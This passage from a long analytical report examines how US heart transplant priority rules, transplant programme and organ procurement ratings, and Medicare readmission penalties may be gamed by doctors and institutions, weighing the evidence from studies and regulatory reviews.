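Some doctors also dispute the main evidence that balloon pump patients were less urgent. By OPTN's three-year review in October 2022, these patients' death rate on the list had become similar to that of Status 3 patients. Several commenters on the later amendment attributed this to the pumps' effectiveness. That cannot by itself explain the change, because patients had the same kind of pump before 2018, when they died about as often as others with Status 2 devices. Likely explanations include healthier patients and shorter waits, which leave less time for complications.

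The dispute affects which remedy is appropriate. Penalties suit doctors who misreport a patient's condition, but they are hard to justify against a doctor who gave a recognised treatment to a patient in shock and recorded it accurately. In such cases, the regulator has to change how much priority the treatment gives a patient.

### Risks, deaths and survival

Temporary devices can cause bleeding, infection, stroke and loss of blood flow to a leg. In *Outcomes of Use of Inotropes at Waitlisting Through Heart Transplantation*, a study of 11,801 recipients, patients supported by inotropes until their transplant died less often in the following year than patients on devices, and fewer had strokes or needed dialysis. Over ten years the risk of death was 19 per cent higher after a balloon pump than after inotropes, and 81 per cent higher after ECMO. Some of this gap reflects the illness that led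 doctors to use a device, so the figures cannot show how much harm a device does to a patient who could have managed on drugs.

A treatment's risks also deter gaming. ECMO earns the highest status, but Khazanie and Drazner suggested in 2019 that its dangers were discouraging doctors from using it more widely. This deterrent seems to have weakened since. Colvin and colleagues count 368 transplants in patients on ECMO, alone or with other devices, in 2024, up from 234 in 2021.

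Deaths did not visibly rise as the use of devices spread. In 2013, 14.9 candidates died for every 100 years that patients spent on the waiting list. The rate had fallen to 8.7 by 2019 and was 8.4 in 2024. Much of the fall came before the new rules could have had much effect, so the rules can explain at most part of it. Survival after transplant held steady. *The changing landscape of temporary mechanical circulatory support devices* (2026) found that 95 per cent of recipients in 2019 and 94.8 per cent in 2024 were alive after 90 days.

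Patients on ECMO appear to have benefited greatly. In a study cited by Quader and colleagues, deaths among these patients on the waiting list fell from 19.3 to 6.3 per cent, and survival six months after transplant rose from 75.9 to 94.2 per cent. Faster transplants probably saved some of them. But the averages would also have improved if centres had started putting healthier patients on ECMO, so the whole gain cannot be counted as lives saved.

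The number of transplant recipients who had only an LVAD, a long-term implanted pump, fell from 1,288 in 2016 to 600 in 2024, while the total number of transplants grew. Most LVAD patients without complications wait at Status 4, where the death rate in 2024 was 4.1 per 100 patient-years, against 10.6 at Status 3. The harm to them is mostly a longer wait, with a continuing risk of infection, stroke and device failure. In the liver areas that Snyder studied, rival centres' efforts to raise their patients' priority largely cancelled out. They cancelled out less completely for hearts, because patients who were stable on an LVAD had no easy way to raise their own priority.

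### The December 2023 amendment

OPTN's committee first considered moving patients on balloon pumps to Status 3, but decided against it because the pump is the best treatment for some patients in severe shock. Instead it proposed requiring centres to show that drugs had already failed, and the OPTN board approved this requirement in December 2023.

Under the amended rule, the centre must have tried inotropes in the seven days before it inserted the device. It can use one drug at a high dose, such as dobutamine at 7.5 micrograms or more per kilogram of body weight per minute, or two drugs at lower doses. Within a single 24-hour period in those seven days, the patient must also have had all of the following:

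- systolic blood pressure below 90
- a cardiac index below 2.0
- a wedge pressure, which reflects the pressure of blood backing up behind the left side of the heart, above 15.

In an emergency the centre can instead report, for example, that it had to resuscitate the patient or that systolic pressure fell below 70. Status 2 lasts 14 days. To renew it, the centre must generally show that the patient is still on inotropes, is unsuitable for a long-term pump, and could not come off the device in the previous 48 hours.

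OPTN (2023) explained that the committee applied the same test to the Impella and similar pumps so that doctors would not simply switch to them. Until then, any pump of this type had qualified a patient in hospital for Status 2, according to OPTN (2018). The committee exempted devices that require major surgery, reasoning that no one would perform such an operation just to gain priority.

OPTN estimated the effect by reviewing 2,206 balloon pump listings from the first three years of the new system. Between 65 and 83 per cent would have failed the new test, depending on the records used. These figures are probably too high, because the Status 2 form had no question about inotropes at the time and some centres must have given them without reporting it. OPTN also assumed that doctors would have treated patients the same way under a different rule, which the events of 2018 give little reason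 to expect.

Of the 251 OPTN members who gave an opinion, 53 per cent supported the proposal and 12 per cent opposed it. Some doctors warned that inotropes can set off dangerous heart rhythms, so the committee let centres stop the drugs and use a device if a patient developed ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal rhythm. It left doctors to decide how long to try the drugs. A centre might meet the drug requirement with a short infusion, though the patient would still need the required blood pressure and heart readings. Under the rule, centres may therefore give some patients a second treatment partly to raise their priority.

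### Pumps and exceptions since the amendment

The amendment took effect on 17 September 2025, after delays in federal approval of the new forms, according to OPTN (2025). The national data for 2024 therefore describe practice under the old criteria.

By then many doctors had already moved from balloon pumps to the Impella. The number of recipients with a balloon pump fell from a peak of 952 in 2021 to 791 in 2024, while the number with an Impella rose to 1,103. *The changing landscape of temporary mechanical circulatory support devices*, which covers a narrower group of recipients, reports that the share with a balloon pump fell from 37.8 per cent in 2019 to 23.5 per cent in 2024, while the share with an Impella rose from 4.2 to 35.3 per cent. Some of that rise is due to relabelling, because the registry did not record the Impella separately until 2021 and added one common model only in 2023.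 Since both devices gave Status 2, priority does not explain why doctors preferred one to the other. But a rule limited to balloon pumps would not have covered the device that most patients on temporary pumps now have.

An earlier reform gives some reason for optimism. In October 2022, OPTN tightened the conditions for renewing a high status under several other device criteria, and renewals fell by nearly half, according to its two-year review (OPTN, 2025).

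The committee expected the 2025 change to produce more exception requests at first. Some members pointed out that a patient with a temporary pump who did not meet the new test for shock had no direct route to Status 3 either, so the centre would need an exception even for that lower status. A fall in Status 2 listings under the device criteria would therefore prove little by itself, because the same patients might be listed through exceptions instead.

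The committee has turned to the exception process, and in September 2025 it discussed replacing the regional boards with a national one and requiring approval before a patient receives the higher status. It had more time for this because OPTN had paused work on a continuous priority score that July. The main obstacle to prior approval is the time it would take. The boards handle between 800 and 3,900 forms a month, most of them tied to exceptions, and the median time to transplant was six days in one group of 3,638 Status 2 candidates that Carmack cites.

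## Report cards for transplant programmes and organ procurement organisations

Regulators also score the institutions that treat transplant patients. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), which analyses US transplant data for the government, reports on every transplant programme twice a year. Medicare uses a separate formula to score organ procurement organisations, the non-profits that recover organs from deceased donors.

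A transplant programme benefits when its patients on the waiting list look sick. A programme rated on survival also benefits from choosing patients and organs that are healthier than they look on paper.

### How SRTR assigns the tiers

SRTR rates programmes from tier 1 (worst) to tier 5 (best) on three measures: survival on the waiting list, how fast patients get a transplant, and whether the new organ still works after a year. SRTR's *Calculating the 5-tier Assessments* explains the method. For organ survival, analysts divide the number of failures by the number expected after risk adjustment for the programme's patients and donors. A ratio of 2 means twice as many failures as expected.

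Luck affects these counts, so the analysts draw a bell-shaped curve showing how likely each value of the true ratio is. The less certain the estimate, the wider the curve. They then give every possible ratio a value, which is higher for ratios below 1 and lower for ratios above it. The programme's score is the average of these values, weighted by the curve:

score = ∫ s(r) p(r) dr

Here *r* is the ratio, *p(r)* is the height of the curve and *s(r)* is the value given to that ratio. The score lies between 0 and 1. A score below 0.125 puts a programme in tier 1, and tiers 2 to 5 begin at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The analysts score deaths on the waiting list in the same way. For transplant speed they reverse the values, because a high ratio is good.

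One death hurts a small programme more than a large one, as Khazanie and Drazner remark. An extra failure raises the ratio by about 0.29 for a programme with 3.4 expected failures, but by only 0.03 for one with 34. The wide curve reduces this effect by pulling a small programme's score towards the middle, but a cautious surgeon may still worry about the next case.

### What a poor rating costs

SRTR moved from three tiers to five in 2016, which put more programmes visibly above or below average, and then temporarily withdrew the new scale. *Reported Effects of the SRTR 5-Tier Rating System on US Transplant Centers* (Rasmussen, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 280 transplant professionals about the new scale. Just over half reported at least one bad effect, such as losing patients or insurers, or worrying the doctors who refer patients. Only 13.7 per cent reported a good one. People at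 programmes with lower ratings reported more harm. These are the impressions of people whose work was being rated, and the researchers did not check them against contracts or referrals.

Medicare's own penalty used to be more severe. Under rules that took effect in 2007, a programme could lose Medicare approval if too many patients died or lost the new organ within a year. It failed if the number of cases exceeded the expected number by more than three and by more than 50 per cent, and the difference was statistically significant. Medicare raised the 50 per cent threshold to 85 per cent in 2016. In 2019 it stopped using the test to re-approve existing programmes, partly because of concern that it made them avoid risk. New programmes still have to meet outcome standards.

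One-year survival remains on SRTR's public site, where insurers and patients can see it. OPTN also reviews programmes with poor results. According to a presentation by the Organ Donation Alliance (2024), it now uses one measure for the first 90 days and another for the rest of the year, counting only organs still working at day 90. *Variability in clinical triggers for organ donation referrals* lists deaths before transplant and the acceptance of organ offers among the other measures now applied to programmes, so a programme that turns down every difficult case can also score poorly.

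Medicare has moved in the same direction. Since July 2025 it has adjusted payments to selected kidney transplant programmes, mainly according to how many transplants they perform. CMS's *Medicare Program Alternative Payment Model Updates and the Increasing Organ Transplant Access* (2026) revised the scheme for its second year.

### Did programmes become more selective?

A programme can be selective when it lists patients, when it removes them from the list and when it answers an organ offer. There is least evidence about listing, because a committee inside the programme decides whom to list and SRTR's measures cover only patients already on the list. Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, call this stage effectively invisible to regulators. If a programme rejected every borderline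 patient at this stage, the national data would show little sign of it.

*Decade-Long Trends in Liver Transplant Waitlist Removal Due to Illness Severity*, by Dolgin, Movahedi and colleagues, covers 90,765 adults on the waitlists of 102 liver programmes from 2002 to 2012. The rate at which programmes removed patients as too sick rose by 16 per cent when the Medicare rule took effect in 2007, then kept rising by about 3 per cent a quarter. According to OR Manager, the number of these removals rose from 2,311 in the five years before the rule to more than 4,300 in the five years after.

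One-year survival after transplant rose from 86.6 to 88.5 per cent, but Pharmacy Times' *Sickest of Liver Transplant Patients Increasingly Excluded from Waiting Lists* reports that the researchers found no significant improvement linked to the rule. Such an improvement might have appeared if programmes had been removing only patients whom a transplant could not help.

The sudden jump in 2007 is suggestive, but the rule applied to every programme at once, so the study had no unaffected group for comparison. A national trend also cannot show whether programmes in trouble with Medicare removed more patients than the others. Dolgin told South Carolina Public Radio (2016) that doctors have no common definition of "too sick to transplant". David Goldberg, a liver specialist at the University of Pennsylvania, suggested to the same station that programmes may have been trying to choose the best candidates.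 Choosing patients this way is still selection, though it may be good medicine when livers are scarce.

Removing dying patients from the waiting list gains a programme much less on the current measure of deaths before transplant than Anagnostides and colleagues imply. They argue that a programme can take a dying heart patient off the list so that the death does not count against it. About 20 per cent of the heart candidates listed from 2010 to 2024 left the list for reasons other than transplant or death. Programmes described more than a third of these patients as too sick and gave "other" as the reason for nearly another third. However, SRTR's *Program-Specific Report* (2026) for a Houston liver programme explains that the current measure includes deaths after removal, unless the patient had recovered, received a transplant or transferred elsewhere.

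Jesse Schold's research group studied 203 kidney transplant programmes between 2007 and 2009, according to an abstract that Clark (2013) reposted on a forum for living donors as *Association of Center Performance Evaluations and Kidney Transplant Volume*. The 46 programmes that received at least one low rating went on to perform 22.4 fewer transplants on average, while the others performed 7.8 more. The low-rated programmes also cut their use of kidneys that had spent a long time in cold storage, which looks like caution about risky organs. But they lost privately insured patients too, which suggests that some of the decline came from insurers and patients going elsewhere.

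These averages imply that the low-rated programmes together lost about 1,000 transplants and the others gained about 1,200, so many transplants may have moved from the first group to the second. *Association between Kidney Transplant Center Performance and the Survival Benefit of Transplantation* (Schold, Buccini and colleagues, 2014) reports that the national total has been stagnant since 2006. That is consistent with such a shift, but it could also mean that ratings held back growth.

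Kidney programmes that accept riskier organs do not seem more likely to get a poor evaluation, since the model already predicts more failures from those organs. If surgeons turn down such kidneys to protect their ratings, they may be responding to a danger that risk adjustment has largely removed.

Anagnostides and colleagues found that small heart programmes accept offers at a rate nearly 50 per cent higher than large ones, even though a small programme has most to lose from a single death. Small programmes receive far fewer offers, and more of their patients die waiting. Large programmes can refuse a heart because another will soon come along. Fear of a poor rating therefore does not fully explain acceptance rates, which also depend on how many offers a programme receives.

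### The rise in heart transplants in May

Anagnostides and colleagues also checked whether programmes respond to the reporting calendar. SRTR's data windows close in April and October. In data on US adult heart transplants from 2010 to 2024, they found a statistically significant rise in May in both the number of operations and the share of offers accepted. They suggest that programmes put off riskier operations until a new cycle begins, when they have more time to make up for a failure.

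The researchers acknowledge that the effect is small, and programmes accept fewer than 1 per cent of offers at any time of year. Other seasonal changes have ordinary causes. More donors die of strokes in cold weather, which raises the supply of hearts in December and January, and hospitals have fewer surgeons on duty during holidays. The researchers saw no clear clinical reason for the rise in May, but there may be one they did not measure.

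The calendar is a bigger problem for their explanation. SRTR copies the data in April and October, but the transplants it then counts are older. The January 2026 reports used data available at the end of October 2025, while their first-year survival figures covered transplants from July 2022 to December 2024. If the period covered moves forward by six months in the next reports, hearts transplanted in April and May 2025 will enter the figures together. A surgeon who wanted to push a risky operation into a later report would have to wait until July. Even then the gain would be slight, because each report covers two and a half years of transplants.

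Programmes might still respond to the April date out of habit or because they misunderstand the rules. But if they were responding to deadlines, a similar rise should appear in November, and the researchers describe one only in spring. Evidence that the extra patients in May were unusually risky would strengthen their case. For now, gaming is a possible explanation for the timing of the rise.

### The Houston indictment

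In January 2026 a federal grand jury indicted the former head of liver transplant surgery at Memorial Hermann, a hospital in Houston, on five counts of making false statements in health care matters. According to *Houston transplant doctor indicted for making false statements in patients’ medical records* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas), he entered false information that made patients on the waiting list ineligible for organ offers, often for months, without the knowledge of the patients or others on their medical team. A programme tells the network which donors it would accept for each patient, so criteria that no donor could meet would stop all offers while the patient still appeared to be waiting.

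These are allegations, and the surgeon is presumed innocent. He was due back in court on 20 August 2026 (Parker, Saavedra and Martinez, 2026, *Former Memorial Hermann transplant physician accused of falsifying patient records*), and no verdict had been reported by early December.

Prosecutors have not stated a motive. It is tempting to supply one from the programme's report card, since its transplanted organs did well:

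| Houston liver programme | Observed | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| Organ failures within a year, adults | 2 | 3.44 |
| Transplants per 100 patient-years of waiting | 23.3 | 88.9 |
| Deaths before transplant per 100 patient-years | 19.9 | 13.7 |

The failures occurred among only 41 transplants, too few to distinguish skill or selection from luck. The transplant rate covers July 2023 to June 2025, a period in which the hospital suspended the programme. It performed 14 liver transplants in the first year and none in the second, which explains much of the shortfall. Secretly blocking offers would also be a poor way to improve the ratings as a whole, because patients who stay on the list without a transplant lower the transplant rate, and some may die, which worsens another measure.

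If the allegations are true, one doctor could, without colleagues noticing, alter an input that determined whether patients received offers. German doctors had falsified records to move patients up the list, whereas the Houston surgeon is accused of falsifying them to keep patients from receiving offers.

### How Medicare ranks organ procurement organisations

The United States has 55 organ procurement organisations, each with its own territory. They have held these as monopolies since the 1980s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to save thousands of lives & billions of dollars* (2026), which supports stricter enforcement. A Medicare rule of December 2020 set out to make them compete, using two rates described in *Population Characteristics and Organ Procurement Organization Performance Metrics*:

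donation rate = donors ÷ potential donors

transplant rate = organs transplanted ÷ potential donors

Potential donors are people aged 75 or under who die in hospital of a cause consistent with organ donation. Medicare adjusts the transplant rate, but not the donation rate, for their ages.

Organisations in roughly the top quarter on both rates go into tier 1 and keep their territory for four years. Other organisations at or above the median on both go into tier 2 and must compete to keep theirs. The rest go into tier 3 and lose their certification unless they win an appeal. Medicare takes the cut-offs from the previous year's results, so in principle every organisation can improve its tier. The first round of decisions is based on each organisation's results for 2024.

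The rule closed off one kind of gaming. Under the old measures, organ procurement organisations reported how many deaths were eligible for donation, and could improve their rates by reporting fewer. The new count comes from death certificates, which they don't fill in. They also cannot choose who dies in their territory, so they have much less scope for selection than a transplant programme. They can influence the numerator of each rate more easily than the denominator.

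In its response to a proposed revision of the rule, the organ procurement organisations' trade association, AOPO (2026), objected that donor hospitals' practices and transplant programmes' decisions about offers also affect the organisations' results. The objection has some merit, because a kidney that every programme refuses counts against the organisation that recovered it, even if the surgeons refused it to protect their own ratings.

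### Pancreases for research

Medicare's definition of an organ includes a pancreas used for research, so a procurement organisation gets the same credit for recovering one as for a transplanted heart. The credit comes from a statute that requires Medicare to count pancreases used for research on islet cells, which make insulin.

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 potential donors and its surgeons recover 360 organs that go to patients. Its transplant rate is 36 per cent. If it also sends 40 pancreases to laboratories, its transplant rate rises to 40 per cent. The research may be worthwhile and the records accurate, but the rate now includes organs that no patient received.

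CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Organ Procurement Organizations Conditions for Coverage* (2026), the revision that AOPO was answering, would stop counting research pancreases as transplants and would require organisations to keep records of organs recovered for research. But someone who gives only a pancreas, and only for islet cell research, would still count as a donor in the donation rate, because the agency reads the statute as requiring this.

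The credit gives organisations a clear reason to recover more research pancreases, but that alone does not show how many they recovered for the score and how many because laboratories needed them. Ending the credit would provide a better test. If organisations then stop recovering pancreases that laboratories still want, they probably started because of the score. If they switch to donors who give only a pancreas, that will be stronger evidence.

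### Allocation out of sequence

An organ procurement organisation is supposed to offer each organ to patients in the order on the list. This can lead to hundreds of refusals while the organ deteriorates. If the organisation thinks it may lose the organ, it can skip the list and offer the organ directly to a programme likely to take it, or to several at once. This is called allocation out of sequence, and the organisation has wide discretion over when to use it.

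Anagnostides and colleagues compile figures from several sources on organs allocated out of sequence. The share of kidneys allocated this way rose from 2 per cent in 2020 to 18 per cent in 2023. The share of all organs was about 19 per cent in 2023 and 20 per cent in 2024. Federal officials began to scrutinise the practice in 2025, and the share fell to 9 per cent by early 2026.

The researchers attribute the rise to Medicare's closer monitoring of wasted organs since 2021. This monitoring does give organisations a reason to skip the list, because the transplant rate counts an organ whoever receives it. But in March 2021 OPTN also changed how it shares kidneys, replacing local territories with a circle of 250 nautical miles around the donor's hospital. Organisations then had to deal with more programmes and arrange more transport, which alone could have led them to skip the list more often.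 Both changes affected the whole country within months of each other, so their effects cannot be separated using the national trend. Comparing organisations close to losing their territory with those that were safe would be more informative.

Discarded organs also became more common during this period, which Anagnostides and colleagues take as a reason to doubt that skipping the list was needed to prevent waste. This is weak evidence either way, because organisations that recover more organs from old or sick donors will have more trouble placing them, and may both skip the list and discard organs more often.

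Skipping the list also doesn't fit the definition of gaming well. If the kidney would otherwise have gone unused, skipping the list produces a real transplant, which is what the score is meant to measure. But if a patient higher on the list would have accepted it, the organisation saves time without changing its score, and that patient loses a kidney, which neither rate records. This is closer to Donald Campbell's warning that indicators distort the processes they monitor than to a false or inflated score.

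The later fall is better evidence that organisations had a choice. Medical need is unlikely to have halved in little more than a year, so either many of the earlier decisions were probably avoidable or organisations now waste some organs they would once have placed. Scrutiny is the most likely cause, since it was aimed at this practice. The incentive may also have weakened, because 2024, the year that counts for the first recertification, had ended by then. The fall does not show that the score caused the rise.

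### The rule in late 2026

Medicare has yet to carry out the first full round of replacements. In January 2026, CMS announced that the number of high-performing organisations had doubled and the number of underperformers had fallen by more than half (CMS, 2026). Some of this improvement may be real, since organisations that could lose their territory had good reason to find more donors. But research pancreases counted as transplants throughout this period, so the tiers alone cannot show how much patients gained.

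In March, CMS (2026) planned to issue the final version of the revised rule in late 2026 and to act against organisations in tiers 2 and 3 once it took effect. The agency does not appear to have published a final rule by early December. The organisations' current agreements expire in January 2027, and the agency plans to extend them where it needs more time to arrange a competition or a handover.

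A Florida judge has allowed the federal rule to go ahead, according to Law360's October article *Organ Procurement Rule Could Spur 'Perverse Incentives'*. In November, organ procurement organisations proposed their own measures, according to AOPO's announcement, *Organ Procurement Organizations Submit Three New Performance Measures for National Endorsement* (2026).

The government has not always waited for the tiers before acting against an organisation. In August it moved to decertify Network for Hope, which serves Kentucky and parts of three neighbouring states, over patient safety failures (Mukherjee, 2026, *HHS moves to decertify organ procurement group over patient safety failures*). Neither of the two rates measures how safely an organisation treats potential donors.

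## Hospital readmission and mortality scores

An ordinary hospital with too many readmissions loses at most 3 per cent of its basic Medicare payments, which is far milder than the penalty for an organ procurement organisation, which can lose its territory. But hospitals themselves report the diagnoses used to calculate their readmission scores. Since 2018 researchers have argued over how much of the reported fall in readmissions was real.

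### How diagnoses become a penalty

The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program covers heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways), bypass surgery, and planned hip or knee replacement. CMS counts an unplanned return to any acute-care hospital within 30 days of discharge, whatever the reason.

Medicare estimates each patient's risk of readmission from age, sex and a few dozen diagnoses. It takes the diagnoses mainly from claims for the patient's care in the twelve months before the stay, and ignores many that appear only in the record of the stay. For each condition, it then calculates an excess readmission ratio by dividing the hospital's predicted readmission rate by the rate expected of an average hospital with the same patients. The predicted rate includes the hospital's own effect, which is the extra or reduced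 risk that remains after adjusting for its patients' diagnoses.

Quality Reporting Center's *Overview of the FY 2024 Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program (HRRP)* (2023) works through the penalty for an invented hospital. In 894 of its 3,389 Medicare stays, the patient also qualified for full Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. That share, 26 per cent, puts the hospital in the fourth of five groups, and Medicare compares it only with hospitals in the same group. A condition counts against the hospital if it had at least 25 cases and a ratio above the group's median. For those conditions:

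penalty = sum of [condition's share of payments × (ratio − group median)]

Medicare also applies a correction that keeps its total savings the same as before it introduced the groups. In the example, the hospital's results for heart attack and COPD counted against it, so it lost 0.34 per cent of its base payments for every Traditional Medicare patient, including those admitted for other conditions.

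The formula determines how much an extra diagnosis is worth to a hospital. Suppose heart failure brings in 8 per cent of a hospital's base payments, its readmission ratio for the condition is 1.05 and the group median is 1. Without the correction, the hospital would lose 0.4 per cent, or $400,000 on payments of $100 million. If recording extra diagnoses raises its expected readmission rate by 5 per cent and the same patients return, the ratio falls to 1 and the loss disappears.

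Medicare penalizes a hospital if its readmission score is above the median for any one condition, so most hospitals lose some money each year, however well hospitals perform as a whole. *Medicare penalizes more hospitals for readmissions* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that about 80 per cent are losing money in the fiscal year that began in October 2026, up from 78 per cent the year before. Scheetz (2026) puts the number of penalized hospitals at 2,334 in *CMS penalizes 2,334 hospitals for high readmissions*. The penalties are usually modest. Becker's Hospital Review reported that only 8.1 per cent of hospitals faced a penalty of 1 per cent or more in the previous year.

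Hospitals also gain less from extra coding because they are compared with one another. Medicare refits its model to recent claims, so if every hospital records 10 per cent more diagnoses, the average ratio stays at about 1 and nobody gains. As with intensive care beds on the old liver list, a hospital gains only if it increases its coding more than its rivals do, and loses if it increases it less. But researchers have usually judged the programme by applying one fixed model to many years of data to see whether readmissions have fallen, and a general rise in coding will mislead them.

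### Ibrahim's estimate

Congress created the programme in March 2010, and the penalties began in October 2012. Readmissions for the targeted conditions fell quickly between those dates, and they fell more at hospitals in the programme than at hospitals outside it.

*Association of Coded Severity With Readmission Reduction After the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (Andrew Ibrahim and colleagues, 2018) examined how much of the larger fall in readmissions at hospitals subject to the penalty depended on how ill their patients were recorded as being. It compared 3,259 of these hospitals with 1,115 exempt ones, using 6.3 million admissions from 2008 to 2014. The readmission rate fell 1.03 percentage points more at the hospitals subject to the penalty after adjustment for recorded severity of illness, but only 0.38 points more without that adjustment. The difference of 0.65 points is 63.1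 per cent of the apparent gain.

The number of secondary diagnoses, those recorded in addition to the main reason for the stay, rose 39 per cent at hospitals exposed to the programme and 20 per cent at exempt ones. This looks like upcoding, but the researchers said it was hard to tell gaming from a real increase in illness, according to *Hospital readmission reduction*, an announcement by their own University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation. One of them, Andrew Ryan, added that hospitals might have recorded too few diagnoses before the programme rather than too many after it.

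The timing and the formula both make deliberate gaming less plausible. Most of the decline came before October 2012. Hospitals knew from 2010 that some risk adjustment would apply, but Medicare published the details only in 2012. The formula also draws on earlier claims, so to make a heart failure patient look sicker, a hospital had to record more during the patient's previous care, before anyone knew the patient would return with heart failure.

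### A longer claim form

Recorded diagnoses also increased because Medicare's electronic claim format changed. Until the end of 2010, the format had room for nine diagnoses, plus a tenth for the cause of an injury. The new format, which Medicare encouraged hospitals to use from January 2011, had room for 25. *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions* (Ody, Msall and colleagues, 2019) found that 81 per cent of admissions in November 2010 had nine or ten diagnoses. In January 2011, 70 per cent had eleven or more. The share with eight or fewer hardly changed, so the extra codes came from patients whose diagnoses had previously filled the available space.

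To remove this effect, the researchers recalculated every patient's risk from only the first nine codes on each claim. Between the law and the first penalties, risk-adjusted readmissions fell 1.04 percentage points a year faster than before when all codes were used, but only 0.54 points faster with nine codes, which is 48 per cent less. Over the thirty months, the nine-code estimate still amounts to an extra fall of 1.35 points from a starting rate of about 20.5 per cent.

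The longer form also helps explain why hospitals subject to the penalty seemed to improve more than exempt ones. The exempt hospitals were critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural. Their patients had fewer diagnoses, so the old limit had left fewer out, and raising it changed these hospitals' figures less. The difference could therefore have arisen even if coders at the larger hospitals weren't thinking about the penalty.

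Ody and colleagues found a second problem with the comparison. The targeted conditions and hospitals started with higher readmission rates. If readmissions fall by a tenth everywhere, a rate of 20 per cent drops two percentage points and a rate of 10 per cent drops only one, which looks like an effect of the programme. When the researchers compared percentage declines, readmissions for the targeted conditions fell by no more than those for other conditions at the same hospitals, or for the same conditions at exempt hospitals. Either the programme had no effect, or it reduced readmissions everywhere by about half as much as earlier studies had reported. The second is possible, since a hospital that starts telephoning its heart failure patients after discharge may well telephone others too. But exempt hospitals had no penalty to avoid, so their similar decline is harder to attribute to the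 programme.

*Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity* (Sukul, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) supports the more mundane explanation. The study, which shares several authors with Ibrahim's, examined 48 million hospital stays. On 1 January 2011 the average number of recorded conditions jumped by 17.7 per cent for the diagnoses in the readmissions programme and by 17.9 per cent for all others. If hospitals had been adding codes mainly to escape the penalty, the increase should have been clearly larger for the diagnoses in the programme.

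One of their results does suggest that the penalty affected how hospitals recorded conditions. After hospitals qualified for federal bonuses for using electronic records, the number of recorded conditions per stay rose by about 0.2 (roughly 8 per cent) for the targeted diagnoses and fell slightly for the rest. However, the count for targeted diagnoses was already growing faster in absolute terms, which may explain some of the difference.

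Sukul and colleagues also tested whether the extra codes helped predict readmission. They measured the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who is readmitted than to one who is not. Adding the recorded conditions raised this chance by 3.8 percentage points before 2011 and by 4.7 afterwards. The researchers took this small improvement as a sign that the coding had changed rather than the patients. It also suggests that the new codes were not simply invented, because worthless codes would not have improved the predictions.

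### Did the official score move?

Khera, Altaf and colleagues (2019), in *Isolating Effects of Medicare Code Slot Expansion on Longitudinal Risk Assessment*, doubted that the longer claim form had distorted the official measures. They studied 4.8 million stays for heart failure, heart attack and pneumonia, drawing on every kind of claim that Medicare uses, including bills from individual doctors. A condition left off a hospital claim because the form was full often appeared on another claim.

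With all claims included, the extra space raised the average number of risk factors by just 0.6 per cent for heart failure and less for the other two conditions. Most of the added risk factors carried little weight in the mortality model. A history of bypass surgery appeared more often, for example, but metastatic cancer and malnutrition did not. Measured mortality risk did not jump significantly for any of the three conditions. Measured readmission risk jumped only when the researchers left out outpatient and doctors' claims.

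Some of these researchers had designed the official measures, so they had a reputation to defend. They say they used many kinds of claim partly to make gaming harder, and their result suggests that this worked. But they looked mainly for a sudden jump, and a score based on the previous twelve months would reflect the extra codes only gradually during 2011. Ody and colleagues measured the change in trend over thirty months, which would detect a gradual effect. Their own rates had a correlation of 0.92 with Medicare's across hospitals, but that is little evidence of whether the two moved together over time.

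The longer form probably distorted research on the programme more than it distorted the penalties. Ibrahim's figure of 63.1 per cent is still valid as the share of the estimated gain that depends on recorded severity. That share includes the effect of the longer form, any real increase in illness and any late correction of incomplete records, so it is not an estimate of gaming alone.

Raw readmission rates avoid this dispute because they are not risk-adjusted. According to MedPAC, the raw rate for all conditions combined fell from 16.7 per cent in 2010 to 15.6 per cent in 2016. MedPAC first published a lower figure for 2016, then corrected it. Most of the fall came before 2014. Risk-adjusted rates kept falling after that, which MedPAC attributes partly to coding and partly to patients actually being sicker.

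MedPAC has some evidence, which does not depend on coders, that admitted patients were sicker. Between 2010 and 2017, admissions per person fell 9.1 per cent for heart failure and 21.9 per cent for pneumonia, probably because doctors treated more of the milder cases outside hospital. The share of heart failure patients well enough to go home without nursing care fell from 49.1 to 45.1 per cent. If the patients still admitted were sicker, the raw figures understate the improvement. MedPAC concludes that the programme worked without raising mortality. The improvement is reasonably well established, but the programme's part in it is not, because Ody and colleagues found similar declines elsewhere.

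### Visits that do not count

A hospital can also change which return visits count as readmissions. When a patient returns, doctors can keep the patient under observation, often in an ordinary bed, and the hospital then bills the visit as outpatient care, so the readmission rate does not rise. Deutschendorf, in *The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, argues that deliberate and growing use of observation may have made the programme look more effective than it was. This is selection, and it would lower the raw rate too, so the raw figures are not wholly safe from gaming. Observation may still be the right care for someone who needs a few hours of treatment.

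Medicare has separate measures of excess days in acute care, which count time under observation and in emergency departments. It reports these measures publicly but does not use them for the readmission penalty.

Hospitals can also avoid penalties through their choice of main diagnosis. In the data of Sukul and colleagues, pneumonia, which the programme covered, fell from 4.9 to 4.4 per cent of stays between 2008 and 2014, while sepsis (blood poisoning), which it did not yet cover, rose from 3.4 to 7.0 per cent. Pneumonia can cause sepsis, so coders often have a choice between the two. The penalty may not explain the shift, because sepsis also generally pays more and doctors were looking harder for it in those years. CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System and Long-Term Care Hospital Prospective* (2026) adds a sepsis measure to the programme, with penalties from fiscal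 year 2030, which will reduce the benefit of choosing sepsis over pneumonia.

In March 2019 MedPAC recommended going further and replacing the programme with a single scheme that gave equal weight to readmissions, deaths and patients' experience, used fixed targets, and counted all conditions together. Hospitals would then gain much less from relabelling patients.

In 2016, new coding advice was to list patients who had both a flare-up of COPD and a chest infection under COPD. The next year, COPD cases rose by 71,000 and pneumonia cases fell by 50,000. The recorded death rate rose for both diseases, but the combined rate fell slightly, from 14.0 to 13.9 per cent. MedPAC suggests that the reclassified patients had been healthier than the average pneumonia patient but sicker than the average COPD patient, so reclassifying them raised both death rates. Nobody had gamed the scores, but a hospital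 judged on either rate alone would have looked worse.

### New York's heart surgery report cards

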